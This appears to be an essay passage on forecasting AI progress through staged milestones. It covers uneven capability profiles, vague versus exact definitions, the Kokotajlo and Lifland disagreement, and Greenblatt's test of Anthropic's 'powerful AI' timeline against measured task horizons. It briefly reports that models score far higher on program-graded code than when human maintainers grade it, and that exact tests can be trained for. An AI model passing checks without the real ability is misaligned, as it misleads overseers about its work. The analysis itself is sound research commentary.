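An agent can meet part of a higher level before it finishes a lower one. Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed human experts at choosing experiments but failed most multi-step programming tasks. On a scale that ranks judgement above whole projects, it is still below the whole-project level if an agent must meet a level and all those below it, but it has reached the top level if meeting any part of a level is enough.

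The same problem arises between fields. METR found similar exponential trends outside software but very different time horizons. Unevenness also depends on the observer's point of view. Lewis imagines a bat scientist who is astonished by human eyesight and appalled by human sonar. AI abilities look out of order partly because ladders list abilities in the order people acquire them.

Forecasters still have to decide what an out-of-order result implies about the levels that agents have missed. In the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, Brendan Halstead took the early results on research taste as a reason to expect the Automated Coder sooner, because if human-level taste is closer than he thought, human-level coding probably is too. This makes sense if the two abilities tend to improve together, and models that do well on one benchmark do tend to do well on others. But the same result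 could mean that taste and coding are less connected than he had assumed, in which case it would be little evidence about when human-level coding will arrive.

An author can put the levels in a fixed order by making each one include all the requirements of the last, as Lifland and Jurkovic did for the superhuman coder, but this hides partial progress. Suppose an agent can build whole projects and has the judgement for the third level, but still breaks old programs that have unwritten rules. It hasn't completed the first level. When developers fix that weakness, it moves straight to the third. Someone who tracked only completed levels would see a long stall and then several levels completed at once, and wouldn't have predicted either.

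### Vague definitions and exact ones

When a level is vague, people on both sides of an argument can claim that the same result supports them. TED-AI has to match top experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, so optimists and sceptics could disagree about whether a system that matched experts at 95% of tasks had reached it. In the comments on an April 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, one reader compared forecasting TED-AI to predicting when spaceships will travel at "almost" the speed of light, where going from 98% to 99% takes far more energy.

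Another reader objected that no company will ever face the choice that defines the Automated Coder. A company that gave up either its engineers or its AI would probably fall behind its competitors, so nobody could observe which loss was worse. The definition also doesn't specify how much losing the engineers may set the company back. One of the forecasters conceded these weaknesses and asked for a better idea. A third reader suggested comparing what a company spends on AI with what it pays its engineers. Companies already know both numbers, but the ratio of AI spending to pay could fall when models become cheaper, even if agents were taking over more of the work.

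Forecasts in story form are even harder to grade. A forecaster at FutureSearch sees an unnerving number of parallels between *AI 2027* and real events but can't measure how many details were right or how close they came. For instance, in the scenario, the US defence department expands its direct contracts with the leading AI company in early 2026. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. One grader could count this as a hit and another as a miss because it came too early.

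Exact definitions avoid these arguments, but companies can train models specifically to meet them. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in mathematics and programming, which companies have targeted. Its fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of those problems and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. This fits the suspicion that models improve faster mainly at what companies train them to do, though Epoch AI had only about a year of data on earlier models for this measure and could have missed a change.

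A model can also pass an exact test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog cites METR's study of project maintainers, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an implied time horizon of about 50 minutes when a program graded its code, but only about eight minutes when maintainers did. A forecaster could fix an exact threshold on one test in advance and track a second test that companies are not training for. If only the first test's score rises, reaching the threshold is probably weaker evidence of the ability.

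### How stages expose disagreements and allow early checks

Despite these problems, stages can show why two people expect different dates. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's settings for the AI Futures Model gave June 2028 for the Automated Coder, and Eli Lifland's gave November 2029. Lifland explained most of the gap in a reply on the AI Futures Project blog. Changing Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months to Lifland's four and a half moved the date to October 2028. Using Lifland's required horizon moved it to December 2029. Kokotajlo thought an 80% horizon of one year would be enough, while Lifland's median estimate was 125 years.

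Those two horizons are seven doublings apart, which would take over two and a half years at Lifland's rate. The change added only 14 months, partly because later doublings can take less time in the model. The two forecasters could therefore agree on nearly everything measurable today and still disagree about the date, because they differ over what the level requires.

Stages also let forecasters find out early that they are wrong, as Ajeya Cotra did by March with her forecast of the time horizon at the end of 2026. But an early check requires a suitable test, and in her follow-up on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubted that her colleagues at METR could make tasks long enough to measure agents through the end of the year.

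### Greenblatt's milestones for Anthropic's forecast

Greenblatt used stages to test Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Dario Amodei's description of such a system includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, working alone on tasks for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In November 2025, Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, turned this into things the system must be able to automate:

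- all or virtually all AI research and development
- virtually all the scientific research that a typical company or laboratory could do remotely
- the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely

If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he will consider the prediction false. He guessed that Anthropic was about 50% confident, since its statements ranged from "we expect" powerful AI by then to saying that it "could" arrive.

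Anthropic had published almost no predictions for the time in between, so Greenblatt wrote some that would fit its date. He took the sequence of events in *AI 2027* and compressed it to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027. He also gave a rule for checking the task lengths. Work inside AI companies is messier than METR's tasks, so he halved METR's 50% horizon to estimate the horizon on internal engineering work. The last column of the table applies this rule to later results:

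| Date | Speed of research engineers | Internal tasks that agents usually complete | Estimate from METR's horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8x | One day | About 6 hours |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Two weeks | At least 8 hours |
| September 2026 | 5x | Many months | About 20 hours, in November |
| December 2026 | Agents automate all or virtually all research engineering | | |

Progress on task length was close to the timeline in March and then fell far behind. METR's old tasks gave only a lower limit for June, but two weeks of internal work would have required a METR horizon of 160 hours. Press reports put the best models at about 40 hours in November. Naam's data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggest that halving METR's horizons to estimate those for internal work may not reduce them enough. The December milestone also looks out of reach, since people were still doing much of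 the research at Anthropic when METR studied the company in the autumn.

The speed of engineers is much harder to grade. Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of about 4x in April and 12x in October, both ahead of the timeline. Kokotajlo's estimate in August was only 2x, behind the timeline's figure for June. Greenblatt defines the speedup by its value to the company, which people tend to overstate when asked how much faster they work. But Cotra's calculation from METR's assessment of Anthropic gives about 10x for research labour as a whole. If that is right, the speedup forecast for September arrived roughly on time, but without the long tasks expected with it.

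Agents also reached one milestone early. In the timeline, they would usually complete huge, easily checked projects, such as rewriting the compiler for the Rust programming language from scratch in C, by October or November 2026. Greenblatt estimated that agents could already do about half of such tasks in March, even when the work would take a person a month or more. He had expected horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were 20 times as long, and he called this a clear error in his forecast.

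His other predictions were also too slow. He had expected December 2026 to match what the table shows for March 2026, with engineers working 1.75 times as fast and agents usually finishing tasks of nearly a day. Under his own rule, agents could do day-long tasks by May.

Greenblatt had written beforehand that if progress was faster than he expected but slower than the timeline, he would expect powerful AI sooner, and he thought Anthropic should expect it later. Progress on task length fell in that range, and he nearly doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, which link computing power to capability, continue "for only a year or two longer". If they do, powerful AI would be likely between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

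The missed milestones do not yet refute Anthropic's original prediction, because the deadline is still months away and Anthropic never endorsed the timeline. Anthropic could reply that it had expected a different path, with large speedups coming before long independent projects. Greenblatt's exercise would have been a stronger test if the company had agreed to the milestones in advance and committed to publishing the data. A reader commenting on a later Redwood Research post suggested that outside forecasters could start by writing the survey they would like AI companies to give their engineers.
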